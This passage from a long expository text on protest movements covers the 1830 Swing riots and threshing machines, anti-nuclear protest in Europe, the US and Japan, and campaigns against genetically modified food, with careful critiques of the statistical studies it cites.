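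To test whether threshing machines caused riots, Caprettini and Voth used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many machines a parish has but affects riots in no other way. Their instrument was the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Heavy clay in Britain tends to hold water and is hard to work, so farmers preferred to sow wheat, their most valuable crop, on lighter land. Parishes with heavy soil should therefore have had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to their laborers' mood. If they also had fewer riots, and soil affects riots only through machines, then the machines must account for the difference.

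The published estimates, with the same adjustments as before, compare a parish made up entirely of heavy soil with a similar parish that has none. The heavy-soil parish had 0.034 fewer known machines and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the number of riots per machine:

−0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4

Nobody can test directly whether soil affects riots only through machines. Caprettini and Voth checked that heavy-soil parishes resembled the others in population density, spending on poor relief, the share of farmland under cereals, and unrest before 1830. The check on earlier unrest provides limited evidence because they found only 0.067 incidents per parish over some seventy years.

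Wheat farming may also have led to riots without threshing machines. Wheat needs many workers at harvest and far fewer in winter, so a wheat-growing parish might have had more idle and angry men in November even if every farmer still used flails. The estimated effect of machines would then include some riots that wheat farming caused in other ways.

### Is the larger estimate believable?

The estimate based on soil is about 16 times the 0.39 from the simple regression. Caprettini and Voth think the simple regression's estimate is too low, partly because farmers avoided machines where riots were likely and because the records miss so many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement mentioning one. Many parishes recorded as having no machines must therefore have had them, which makes the difference in unrest between parishes with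 and without machines look smaller than it was.

But the missing machines also inflate the larger figure, because the 0.034 in the calculation counts only known machines. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, which is roughly 36 out of 320, a parish of heavy soil would have had about 0.31 fewer actual machines. Dividing 0.218 by 0.31 gives about 0.7 riots per machine. One in nine is only a rough guide, since it comes from parishes where rioters attacked machines and leaves out machines that appear only in the farm surveys. Still, 0.7 is much more plausible than 6.4, because the average parish had 0.3 riots and only 3.5 percent of parishes had three or more.

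The implied total is also too high. Multiplying 6.4 riots per machine by the roughly 600 known machines gives about 3,800 riots, but the data contain about 3,000. Correcting for missing machines doesn't change this total, because there would be nine times as many machines, each with a ninth of the effect. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 9.5, and the lower end would imply about 1,900 riots. So the soil evidence makes it likely that threshing machines caused a good deal of unrest, but it doesn't reliably show how many riots each machine caused.

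### Nearby towns and lost commons

The link between threshing machines and riots was much weaker near manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the closest of 15 manufacturing centers and split the parishes into a nearer and a farther half. In the nearer half, each machine was associated with only about a third as many additional riots as in the farther half. They interpret this as laborers who could find work in a town choosing what Hirschman called exit (leaving) over voice (protest).

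But they did not observe anyone leaving. Also, 11 of the 15 centers were in Lancashire, Cheshire or Yorkshire, so the nearer half of the parishes may differ in other ways, such as wages and the type of farming. They could not use soil to settle the matter, because it predicted machines too weakly once they had split the parishes. They therefore went back to the simple regression and called the results suggestive.

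The same caution applies to enclosure. When landowners took over common land, laborers lost the grazing that had supported them when wages stopped. Threshing machines were associated with more riots where landowners had enclosed an above-average share of the land.

Enclosure does not seem to have started riots by itself. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found no overall relationship between enclosure and the number of riots in a parish, but found that riots spread more easily from neighboring parishes into enclosed ones. Both studies suggest that losing the commons left laborers more exposed to a further loss, whether or not they resented enclosure itself.

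In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He argued that someone will always throw a match, so researchers need to explain why the forest was dry. The interview also contrasts threshing with most later job losses, such as those of telephone operators, which affected only a few percent of the workforce. Threshing had occupied a large part of the rural workforce for months every year.

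### How riots spread

Farmers had been buying threshing machines in large numbers for twenty years by 1830, so the machines cannot explain why so many riots broke out in the same few weeks. A poor harvest in 1829 had made laborers worse off, and the first riots then led to more.

Aidt and colleagues followed 10,335 English parishes through 40 weeks, from June 1830 to April 1831. They compared each parish with itself in other weeks, so fixed differences such as soil or long-standing poverty could not produce the result. One more riot within ten kilometers raised a parish's expected number of riots in the following week by 0.0029, more than half the weekly average of 0.0054. A typical parish had 34 neighbors to which unrest could spread. They estimate that, at the height of the wave, a riot led to about 1.7 more nearby within a week, enough for the riots to multiply rapidly.

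News seems to have traveled by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots in the week after it, mainly when there had already been riots close to the fairground. At Norwich, reports of concessions by the local authorities appear to have circulated at a fair on 27 November, and riots broke out in several surrounding parishes two days later. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no detectable difference, and most farm laborers could not read.

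Arrests reduced rioting in the same parish the following week but had no measurable effect on rioting in neighboring parishes. Aidt and colleagues take this to mean that laborers considered the risk of punishment in their own parish, but that riots spread because people copied their neighbors, not because they had heard that the authorities were weak. They had no systematic data on concessions, so they could not test whether news of a wage increase in the next village encouraged people to riot.

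Contagion may also have inflated the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine. Neighboring parishes often have similar soil, so a parish with light soil was likely to have rioting neighbors as well as machines of its own. Aidt and Leon-Ablan calculated that a change in local conditions that caused one more riot would lead to an average of 3.15 more elsewhere.

### Local leaders

Local leaders helped riots spread but do not seem to have started them. As signs of leadership, Aidt and Leon-Ablan used the number of craftsmen, traders and professionals in each parish and the petitions it had sent to Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights and political reform. Riots spread more readily from neighboring parishes to those with more of these people or petitions. Where there were no riots nearby, none of these measures was associated with more unrest, but cereal-growing areas had more riots whether or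 not their neighbors rioted.

This evidence partly supports both the grievance and the resource explanations. Economic hardship seems to have been necessary to start the wave, and people with some education and independence helped spread it further than hardship alone would have. But a petition against slavery is an indirect sign of who might have organized a riot. Parish counts also cannot show whether the same people met, planned or raised money between incidents. Agricultural laborers had no union at the time, and historians have found no convincing evidence of national coordination.

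The wave of riots ended after a few months. Each parish had a limited number of targets, and work in the fields picked up as winter ended. The government that took office in November 1830 also arrested about 2,000 people within a month. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government commuted most of them.

### Effects on machines and on Parliament

The laborers may have been more successful than the Luddites. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and the historian George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their former scale after the riots. But farmers who could hire men cheaply had less reason to buy a machine, whether or not they feared another riot.

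The riots may also have helped change who could vote, which was not among the rioters' main demands. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved a bill to reform Parliament by 302 votes to 301. The government then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the election's results with those of earlier elections. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by supporters of reform. That share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, and on average the riots would account for 5.2 percentage points of the increase.

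Riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them. This makes it less likely that the riots simply happened in places that already favored reform. Aidt and Franck argue that voters who had seen the violence wanted limited reform to prevent a revolution.

Aidt and Franck (2019) found less sign of this fear among members of Parliament. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* examines the March 1831 vote, which the reform bill won by a majority of one. Violent unrest in towns somewhat influenced how members voted, but unrest in the countryside did not. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. The Great Reform Act became law in June 1832 and extended the vote to more householders and tenants, but farm laborers still could not vote.

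## Counts of anti-nuclear protest across countries

Opponents of nuclear power mostly feared future harms, such as a reactor accident or a slow leak of radiation, and few expected to lose work, whereas the machine-breakers of 1811 and 1830 were protesting wage losses they had already suffered. Because many countries planned reactors at about the same time, researchers can compare them to see whether people protested most where the danger was greatest, where a movement already existed, or where they had a chance of winning.

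### The first opponents of reactors

A labor union led the first public fight over nuclear power in the United States. *The Citizen Groups in the Nuclear Power Protest Movement* (Garcia, 1993) describes how the United Auto Workers challenged an experimental reactor planned for Lagoona Beach, south of Detroit, in 1956. The government's own safety advisers had found too little proof that the reactor could run without endangering the public, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, kept their report from Congress. Many of the union's members lived within fifty miles of the site, and they objected as neighbors rather than as workers whose jobs were threatened. The union lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and the reactor partly melted down in 1966.

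Local campaigns had more success. In 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a reactor in Queens, half a mile from Manhattan. Residents and scientists objected at public hearings, and a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that he wouldn't live in Queens with a reactor nearby. The company withdrew its application in January 1964. In the same year a California utility gave up its plan for a plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, report that the opponents included ranchers, dairymen, students, former communists and far-right libertarians. They wanted to protect the scenery at first and later took up reactor safety. Their association grew from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000.

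The campaign against a nuclear plant at Wyhl, a village in the winegrowing country of the upper Rhine, became the model for later campaigns in Europe and America. Farmers and winegrowers there feared radiation, but they also feared that steam from the cooling towers would bring fog, spoil their grapes and threaten their livelihoods. When construction began in February 1975, local people occupied the site. Police cleared it within days, but a crowd of perhaps 28,000 soon took it back, and protesters held it for months. Students from nearby Freiburg, church groups and French activists from across the river joined them. Court cases delayed the plant for years, and the state government eventually shelved it.

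American activists calling themselves the Clamshell Alliance borrowed the idea of an occupation for Seabrook, New Hampshire, where regulators had approved a plant in 1976. According to The Harvard Crimson's *We Just Can't Afford*, 18 members walked onto the site that August and 180 followed three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people marched in, and police arrested 1,414 of them. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986) describes how the prisoners, held in National Guard armories, refused bail together until the governor agreed to favorable terms for their release about two weeks later. Three dozen similar groups formed around the country within a year.

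The alliance made decisions by consensus, which helped the prisoners stay united. Downey found that the same egalitarian ideals later made it hard to change tactics, and the group split after a few years of arguing over civil disobedience and consensus itself. The Seabrook plant began operating in 1990.

Few unions followed the auto workers' example. American building unions generally supported nuclear plants, which gave their members years of well-paid work, and in 1977 German works councils organized large rallies in favor of nuclear power. People worried about their livelihoods therefore mostly mobilized in support of nuclear power. The German trade union federation did not call for an end to nuclear power until May 1986, a few weeks after the Chernobyl accident.

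### Three Mile Island: joiners and stay-at-homes

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Roughly 150,000 people left the area for days or weeks. O'Brien (1979) reported for a local newspaper, in *The rally*, that most demonstrators at a rally in Harrisburg on 8 April were not the usual activists.

The accident also affected people far away. In Austin, Texas, a February poll had put support for a nuclear project the city had joined at nearly 60 percent. When the city voted on whether to stay in the project, nine days after the accident began, opponents won 49 percent, according to The Dickinsonian, a college newspaper. In September, about 200,000 people attended a rally in New York City, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Three Mile Island accident*. *Ideological Themes in the Antinuclear Movement*,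 a survey of 420 demonstrators at a national rally, found that they had varied reasons for opposing nuclear power but agreed that the country should shut its plants.

Existing groups organized much of the early protest after the Three Mile Island accident. Demilo and Forst reported in *Anti-Nuclear Protesters Rally in Boston* that members of the Clamshell Alliance began planning the rally as soon as they realized how serious the accident was, and drew nearly 2,500 people. Near the plant, opponents had founded Three Mile Island Alert in 1977, two years before the accident (Fairewinds Energy Education). Edward Walsh, who studied the local protests, did not think the new grievance alone explained them. He wrote that groups form more readily where "an organized protest ideology is already available" (quoted in Williams and Payne).

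The most useful evidence on who did not take part comes from *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983). After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, Unit 1. Walsh and Warland asked residents for their views on the restart and compared members of protest organizations with people who shared their view but had not joined. Only 5 percent of residents were undecided, yet 87 percent of opponents had taken no part in the organized campaign against the restart, and 98 percent of supporters had taken no part in organized support for it.

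Olson expected most people to free-ride out of self-interest. Most did free-ride, even next to a damaged reactor, but his explanation fit only about a quarter of those who stayed out. Slightly more said they hadn't known of any active group. For them the obstacle was recruitment, which organizers can improve.

Thirteen percent of the restart's opponents joined an organization, roughly three times the rate at which people attended a demonstration in the Dutch peace study by Klandermans and Oegema. About three-quarters of the 114 people interviewed in that study were open to the demonstration's aims, but only 4 percent attended, according to McAdam, McCarthy and Zald in *Social Movements*. Joining an organization also usually takes more commitment than going to a single demonstration. The accident may have produced an unusually active population, though surveys in two countries with different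 questions can't establish that.

The people who joined were more liberal than those who did not, followed politics more closely, had more connections outside the area, and were more likely to have opposed nuclear power before the accident. These differences fit poorly with the idea that a suddenly imposed grievance works mainly by turning bystanders into activists.

However, newcomers joined in some places. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared four protest groups that formed after the Three Mile Island accident. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through friends. In the other two, people with few earlier ties came together over a shared grievance. The groups still differed in their networks and political outlook two years later. *To Fukushima with love* (2014), a study of long-term activists around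 Three Mile Island, similarly suggests that a direct threat motivated some of them, while others had an inner commitment to activism.

The campaign lasted for years and went as far as final appeals in the courts, but it did not achieve its main local aim. The owner restarted Unit 1 in 1985. Walsh spent six years on fieldwork among activists, sympathizers and defenders of the industry.

### Chernobyl as a natural test

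The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 lets researchers compare responses to the same accident across countries. Fallout reached many countries within days, and none of their governments or movements had chosen the timing. Studies of people near one damaged plant cannot show how much the response depended on local politics.

Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the response to the Chernobyl accident in four countries by counting the protests reported in one newspaper from each: the *Frankfurter Rundschau* in Germany, *Le Monde* in France, *NRC Handelsblad* in the Netherlands and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in Switzerland. They grouped the protests into four-month periods, but counted the last five days of April 1986 in the following period so that no period mixed protests from before and after the accident. They checked the counts against other sources within each country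 and found that the newspapers had reported nearly all the important protests.

The number of protests rose sharply in Germany, slightly in France and Switzerland, and not at all in the Netherlands. Turnout also rose most in Germany. It increased substantially in Switzerland because of a few large demonstrations, but hardly changed in France. In the Netherlands, a few dozen people came to the rallies that activists managed to organize. Large numbers of Germans also protested in Saarbrücken against the French power station at Cattenom, which went unchallenged in France.

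In Germany, protest against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had been growing since 1985, and 80,000 people demonstrated there less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, already opposed the plant, and after the accident they resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years. Some politicians in the governing parties also expressed doubts. Opponents therefore had influential allies, and they still had a reason to protest because the federal and Bavarian governments intended to finish the plant.

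The Dutch anti-nuclear movement had lost most of its strength after failing to close the country's two working reactors in 1981. The government was about to choose sites for two more, which might have revived the movement. But after the Chernobyl accident, with an election weeks away, ministers postponed the decision and ordered new safety studies, leaving little to protest against. The Swiss government did much the same in October 1986, when it postponed a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst. In France, the Socialists had continued the nuclear program after winning power in 1981, and all the main parties still supported it after Chernobyl.

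Governments also influenced how dangerous the fallout seemed. French authorities maintained that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no prominent politician contradicted them. The German federal government also denied any acute health risk, but it could not control state and local officials, some of whom banned fresh vegetables and closed playgrounds. Lettuces were left in the ground on the German side of one Rhine bridge, while French officials across the river declared similar lettuces harmless.

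This is strong evidence against the idea that an accident automatically produces protest, but weaker evidence that exposure made no difference. Germany and Switzerland had higher turnout than France and the Netherlands, and also higher average radiation doses over the following year. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could measure the fallout reliably in the first weeks and that it varied enormously within countries. Parts of France stayed quiet despite recording up to four hundred times the normal level of radiation, while crowds gathered at Brokdorf in northern Germany, where little fallout landed.

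The four-country comparison also leaves out Italy, Austria and Finland, which received the highest average doses. In May 1986, some 150,000 to 200,000 people marched in Rome against the Italian nuclear program. Including Italy might therefore have shown a closer link between exposure and protest.

Germany had the strongest movement before the accident and also the most divided politicians. Resource mobilization theory and political opportunity theory both predict a surge in protest there, so the German case can't show which factor mattered more. The Dutch case also fits both theories, since the movement there was weak and lost its target when the accident happened.

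### Public opinion in eight countries

Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared eight countries on how much of their planned nuclear power they achieved and how public opinion changed. For the first measure, they divided the share of electricity that nuclear power supplied in 1988 by the share that planners in 1974 had expected it to supply. France planned 68 percent and reached 70, or 103 percent of the plan. They measured opinion as the percentage of people who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who thought it worthwhile.

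| Country | Share of 1974 plan achieved by 1988 | Opponents' lead, 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead, 1987 (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 132% | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| France | 103% | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Switzerland | 84% | −2 | 10 | +12 |
| Germany | 72% | 11 | 19 | +8 |
| United Kingdom | 44% | −32 | 1 | +33 |
| Netherlands | 11% | 26 | 27 | +1 |
| Italy | 0% | −24 | 46 | +70 |
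| Denmark | 0% | −3 | 49 | +52 |

Opinion turned most sharply against nuclear power in Italy and Denmark, which generated none in 1988, and moved slightly in its favor in France and Belgium, which exceeded their plans. Across the eight countries, the share of nuclear plans achieved and the shift in opinion against nuclear power have a rank correlation of about −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

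Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion mostly followed the movement's success or failure. In France, people who saw that they could not stop the reactors came to accept them. Where governments abandoned their plans, the public took this as proof that something was wrong with nuclear power. The figures for 1978 give this argument some support. Countries with more opposition that year built a somewhat larger share of what they had planned, with a rank correlation of about 0.44. They should have built a smaller share if hostile publics had forced governments to retreat.

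The change in opinion may instead reflect where opinion started. Italy and Britain began with large majorities in favor of nuclear power, so support had a lot of room to fall, while Dutch opinion was already strongly opposed and barely changed. The change in opinion has a rank correlation of −0.81 with starting opinion, almost as strong as its correlation with how much each country built. Eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Without Italy and Denmark, the correlation between building and the change in opinion weakens to −0.6.

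The order of events in Italy is also a problem for the argument. Italy had working reactors in the 1970s, and its figure is zero because they had stopped. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the government then gave up the program. The 70-point swing had happened by the year of that vote, so opinion probably helped cause the success rather than followed it. Denmark fits the argument better because its parliament dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985, before the 1987 survey, but that survey also came a year after Chernobyl. Yearly polls from the same countries would show whether opinion or policy usually changed first.

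Not all the reductions can be credited to protesters. Koopmans and Duyvendak acknowledge that Britain is an exception, since the movement there was weak and technical and managerial problems within the industry caused most of the delays. The Swiss figures are also less comparable than the others because they come from referendums in 1979 and 1990 instead of surveys.

### Winning, losing and turnout

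Greater public hostility to nuclear power did not always mean larger protests. From 1975 to 1989, anti-nuclear protests drew a total of 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France, counting each person once for every protest they attended. The Dutch were the most hostile of the four publics to nuclear power and the French the least, but both protested less than the Germans and Swiss.

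Koopmans and Duyvendak explain this with a version of Eisinger's curve, in which protest lasts longest where a movement wins sometimes. People give up if they always lose, as in France. If they win easily, as the Dutch did against planned reactors, they are left with harder targets, such as closing plants that already run. This is a sensible account of each country's history, but many different curves could fit data from only four countries.

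American evidence covers far more places. Piazza and Perretti compared 341 anti-nuclear protests that *The New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995 with the fate of 237 planned reactors, of which utilities canceled 108. They followed about 2,000 counties within 100 miles of at least one proposed reactor. Nearby counties had 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest than otherwise expected after a utility canceled a reactor, and 14 percent less after a utility completed one. Completion was also associated with a 2.3 percent rise in protests about other matters, perhaps because defeated activists found new causes.

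Winning therefore seems to have encouraged American protesters, at least while there were other reactors to oppose. The Dutch movement faded after its victories because it had few reactors left to oppose. The American figures don't prove that cancellations caused the extra protest, because a utility may abandon a reactor where it sees opposition growing, and that opposition would have produced more protests anyway. Piazza and Perretti used only cancellations from earlier years to predict protest, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

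Exposure to proposed reactors alone also does not easily explain where Americans protested. Utilities proposed many reactors in the South and Midwest, but newspapers reported few protests there. California and the Pacific Northwest had many protests despite having few proposed reactors. Some of this pattern may reflect what a New York newspaper chose to cover.

The effect of these protests is harder to determine. Utilities canceled nearly half of their planned reactors, but construction costs were rising, inflation was high and the economy had slowed. Protesters probably contributed through lawsuits and hearings, which delayed projects that were already losing money.

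### Open and closed political systems

In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. For each country, he asked whether outsiders could get their demands heard through parties, legislatures and official hearings, and whether the government could carry out a policy once it had decided on one.

He argued that the answer to the first question shaped tactics. Swedish and American opponents had access to official channels and relied more on lobbying, lawsuits and votes. French and German opponents lacked access to most of these channels and turned more often to occupations and clashes with police. The answer to the second question affected results. The French state controlled the electricity company and faced weak courts, so it could build reactors despite large protests. In West Germany and the United States,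 judges, regional authorities and private utilities could slow a project down, and the outcome was often stalemate. Sweden's government was accessible and effective, and it changed course after nuclear power became an election issue.

A study by Nelkin and Pollak, summarized by McAdam and colleagues, also supports the contrast between France and Germany. The two movements looked much alike at first, but German opponents could keep fighting through many stages of official review, while French opponents had few such opportunities and their movement soon shrank.

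Kitschelt's scheme explains differences between countries better than changes within them. In the late 1970s the French movement mobilized more people than any other in Europe, under the same centralized state that later defeated it. Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute its decline to party politics. While in opposition, the Socialists had supported the movement and raised hopes of a change in policy, but they kept building reactors once they were in office. A movement's chances can therefore collapse in a single election even if the courts, ministries and constitution don't change.

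All these comparisons treat the grievance as roughly the same in every country and examine what else might explain the differences in protest. They show that fear of reactors was not enough to produce mass opposition, but they cannot show that it was unimportant, because every country compared had reactors or plans to build them.

### Fukushima and the return of support

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within weeks, organizers counted about 250,000 people at demonstrations in four German cities. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, and opponents were campaigning against the extension when the accident happened. As in 1986, a distant disaster strengthened a movement that was already active. Merkel reversed the extension,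 and the Greens won control of the state government in Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl is. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

The Japanese had far more reason to be afraid than the Germans, and their protests grew into the country's largest in decades. Organizers put the crowd at a Tokyo rally in July 2012 at 170,000, and police put it at 75,000. But a party friendly to nuclear power won the election that December, and utilities began restarting reactors in 2015. German opponents, who had a stronger party on their side, won more.

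Support for nuclear power has since recovered in many countries, as people have worried more about climate change, and about the supply and price of gas after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the United States, Gallup found 44 percent in favor of nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. When Germany shut its last reactors, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought it was the wrong decision. Koopmans and Duyvendak's argument implies the opposite, since the German movement had just won everything it asked for. But opponents of the closures held only small rallies, so majority opinion again did not produce a mass movement.

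Waging Nonviolence (2024) interviewed veterans of the Clamshell Alliance who still opposed nuclear power 47 years after their arrests at Seabrook. Three Mile Island Alert, which opposed restarting the plant's Unit 1 in the 1980s, is again campaigning against a restart. The owner closed Unit 1 in 2019 because it was losing money, and in 2024 announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers.

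## Campaign histories of genetically modified food

Shoppers could refuse to buy genetically modified (GM) food if they could identify it, whereas households could not refuse nuclear electricity, because it came through the same wires as all other power. Scientists make GM crops by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, for example so that it survives a weedkiller. American farmers first grew GM soybeans commercially in 1996, and ships carried part of the harvest to Europe that autumn. By 1999, European supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own products and European governments had stopped approving new GM crops. Most Americans kept eating the same ingredients, often without knowing it.

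### Soybeans after mad cow disease

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had said for years that beef was safe. The cattle had caught BSE from feed containing animal remains. Levidow (2009), in *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech*, says that expert advisers had assumed everyone would follow the safety guidelines. He also cites a European Parliament report which found that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), had covered up the problem to protect the beef market.

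In the same year, the EU approved a GM soybean from the American company Monsanto without requiring a label. Traders mixed it with ordinary soybeans, and manufacturers put soy in so many processed foods that shoppers could not practically avoid it. Greenpeace activists in dinghies delayed shipments at several ports, and a French newspaper warned of "mad soya." In January 1997, the European Commission approved a GM maize over the objections of most member governments.

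Nobody had fallen ill from the soybeans, so they were not a suddenly imposed grievance like the Three Mile Island accident. Beef had made people ill, and people who no longer trusted food regulators could express their distrust by refusing the soybeans. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, found that earlier disputes over biotechnology had started at different times in different countries. From 1997 they started at almost the same time, because the unlabeled food reached every country at once and Greenpeace had offices in many of them.

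Austria's controversy began slightly earlier, after a scandal over its first field trial in 1996. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. They had to go to a public office to sign, which takes more effort than answering a poll. Spain, Portugal and Finland belonged to the same market and went through the same food scares, but none had a controversy large enough to make its government act.

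### Supermarkets, wrecked crops and the moratorium

British shoppers initially accepted GM food. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a prominently labelled GM tomato purée for less than the ordinary kind, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans over the next few years. In early 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland declared its own products GM-free. That summer the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, and his institute removed him from his post. When other scientists publicly supported him in February 1999, GM food was the main news story in Britain for more than a week. All the major supermarket chains then said they would ban GM ingredients from their own brands. In March, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer formed a group with chains from France, Ireland, Switzerland, Belgium and Italy to cooperate on supplies.

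Other opponents destroyed crops. Members of the Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, wrecked GM seed maize in 1998, and a network of "voluntary reapers" later took up the practice. In Britain a campaign called GenetiX Snowball pulled up plants openly and invited others to do the same. Unlike the Luddites, who had blackened their faces to hide their identities, many of these activists wanted to be tried in court because it gave them publicity. In 2000 a British jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had cut down a field of GM maize. The raids involved few people, but they made field trials a liability for companies. In March 1998 the firm AgrEvo destroyed its own French trials to avoid more bad publicity.

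The EU's approval process for GM products stalled during 1998. In June 1999 France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any new approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including labels and a way to trace GM ingredients. The halt became known as the de facto moratorium because no law imposed it, and it lasted until May 2004.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about EU restrictions on GM products. Three years later its panel found that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment, but it did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The decision had little commercial effect, because trade law could not make supermarkets stock or farmers grow products that consumers would not buy. In 2015 the EU let its members ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, and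 more than half of them did so.

The opponents won only where shoppers could see GM ingredients on a label. European livestock farmers kept importing GM soy for feed, and EU law does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it.

### Why retailers gave way

The British and American movements had similar aims, but the British one closed a national market to GM food, while the American one had almost no effect. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) explains the difference by following food along its commodity chain, the series of businesses that bring a crop from the seed company to the shopper. Activists in London could not put direct pressure on Monsanto or the farmers who used its seed, because neither sold to the public. If a supermarket, which does sell to the public, refuses GM ingredients, its suppliers must find others, and the demand for non-GM crops passes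 back through manufacturers and grain traders to the farmer.

British supermarkets were easy to pressure. *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a student's summary of the article, reports that the four largest chains made over 70 percent of British grocery sales, compared with 27 percent for the four largest in the United States. Activists therefore had only a few companies to persuade, and once one went GM-free, the others risked losing customers to it. Store brands also made up a larger share of packaged grocery sales in Britain than in the United States, at 33 percent against 18 percent in 1992. A shopper who objects to an ingredient in a Sainsbury's pie will blame Sainsbury's, which also decides the recipe.

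Retailers had little to gain by resisting the campaigns. GM soybeans saved farmers work and earned money for seed companies, but they gave supermarkets nothing to advertise. Even a small chance of losing customers could outweigh the benefit of stocking them, so the threat of a boycott could be enough. The free-rider problem was also smaller, because shoppers give up far less by switching brands than workers do by striking.

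Some evidence from the United States supports the mechanism. Few Americans had marched against GM potatoes or wheat. In a review of Schurman and Munro's 2010 book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Messer reports that Monsanto gave up selling both crops because food processors, retailers and restaurants feared losing customers at home and abroad.

But the number of retailers cannot be the whole explanation. The five largest American food retailers raised their share of sales from 20 percent in 1993 to almost 50 percent by the late 2000s, according to the agricultural assessment on the Weltagrarbericht website, yet they did not abandon GM ingredients. Schurman and Munro also emphasize culture. American grocers saw food manufacturers as allies against labeling, and American shoppers trusted regulators more and cared more about price. By the time the chains had grown, GM crops were also in most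 processed food and therefore much more expensive to remove.

### American campaigns for labels

American opponents had both time and ideas. Schurman and Munro's *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006) traces the movement to the United States in the 1970s, some twenty years before GM soybeans reached Europe. Activists sued to stop early field trials in the 1980s, but in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that GM foods needed no special label. In 2000 food companies recalled taco shells and other products containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Seifert notes that even this scandal did not produce the kind of political pressure seen in Europe.

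The largest early response came in 1997, when the U.S. Department of Agriculture proposed rules that could have allowed GM ingredients in organic food, the one easy way to avoid them. More than 275,000 people and groups sent comments, which were mostly hostile, and the department backed down. Americans who disliked GM food could then buy organic, which fits Hirschman's argument that an easy exit reduces complaints.

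Later campaigns asked for labels instead of bans and took the question to voters. All five of the main state ballot measures failed:

| Measure | Vote for labels | Supporters' spending (about) | Opponents' spending (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon 2002 | 29.5% | $0.2 million | $5.5 million |
| California 2012 | 48.6% | $9 million | $46 million |
| Washington 2013 | 48.9% | $8 million | $22 million |
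| Colorado 2014 | 34.5% | $1 million | $16 million |
| Oregon 2014 | 49.97% | $8 million | $21 million |

In California, campaigners collected nearly a million signatures to get the measure on the ballot, and about six million people voted for it. In one series of polls, support fell from 61 percent in September to 44 percent in late October, while opponents ran advertisements predicting lawsuits and higher food prices. The 2014 Oregon measure lost by 837 votes.

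Supporters of labeling came closest to winning where opponents outspent them by the smallest ratios. Money probably changed some votes, but the table can't show how many, because donors also give more to campaigns they expect to be close. Olson's point that voting takes little effort also applies here. Nearly half of California's voters voted for labels, yet the state had no movement nearly that large.

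The companies' spending suggests that they worried about their brands too. In Washington, the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected money from members such as Coca-Cola and Nestlé in a "Defense of Brands" account, which hid the companies' names from the public during the campaign. A court later fined the association $18 million for concealing the donors. American manufacturers had as much reason as British supermarkets to worry about their brands, but they responded by jointly opposing the label.

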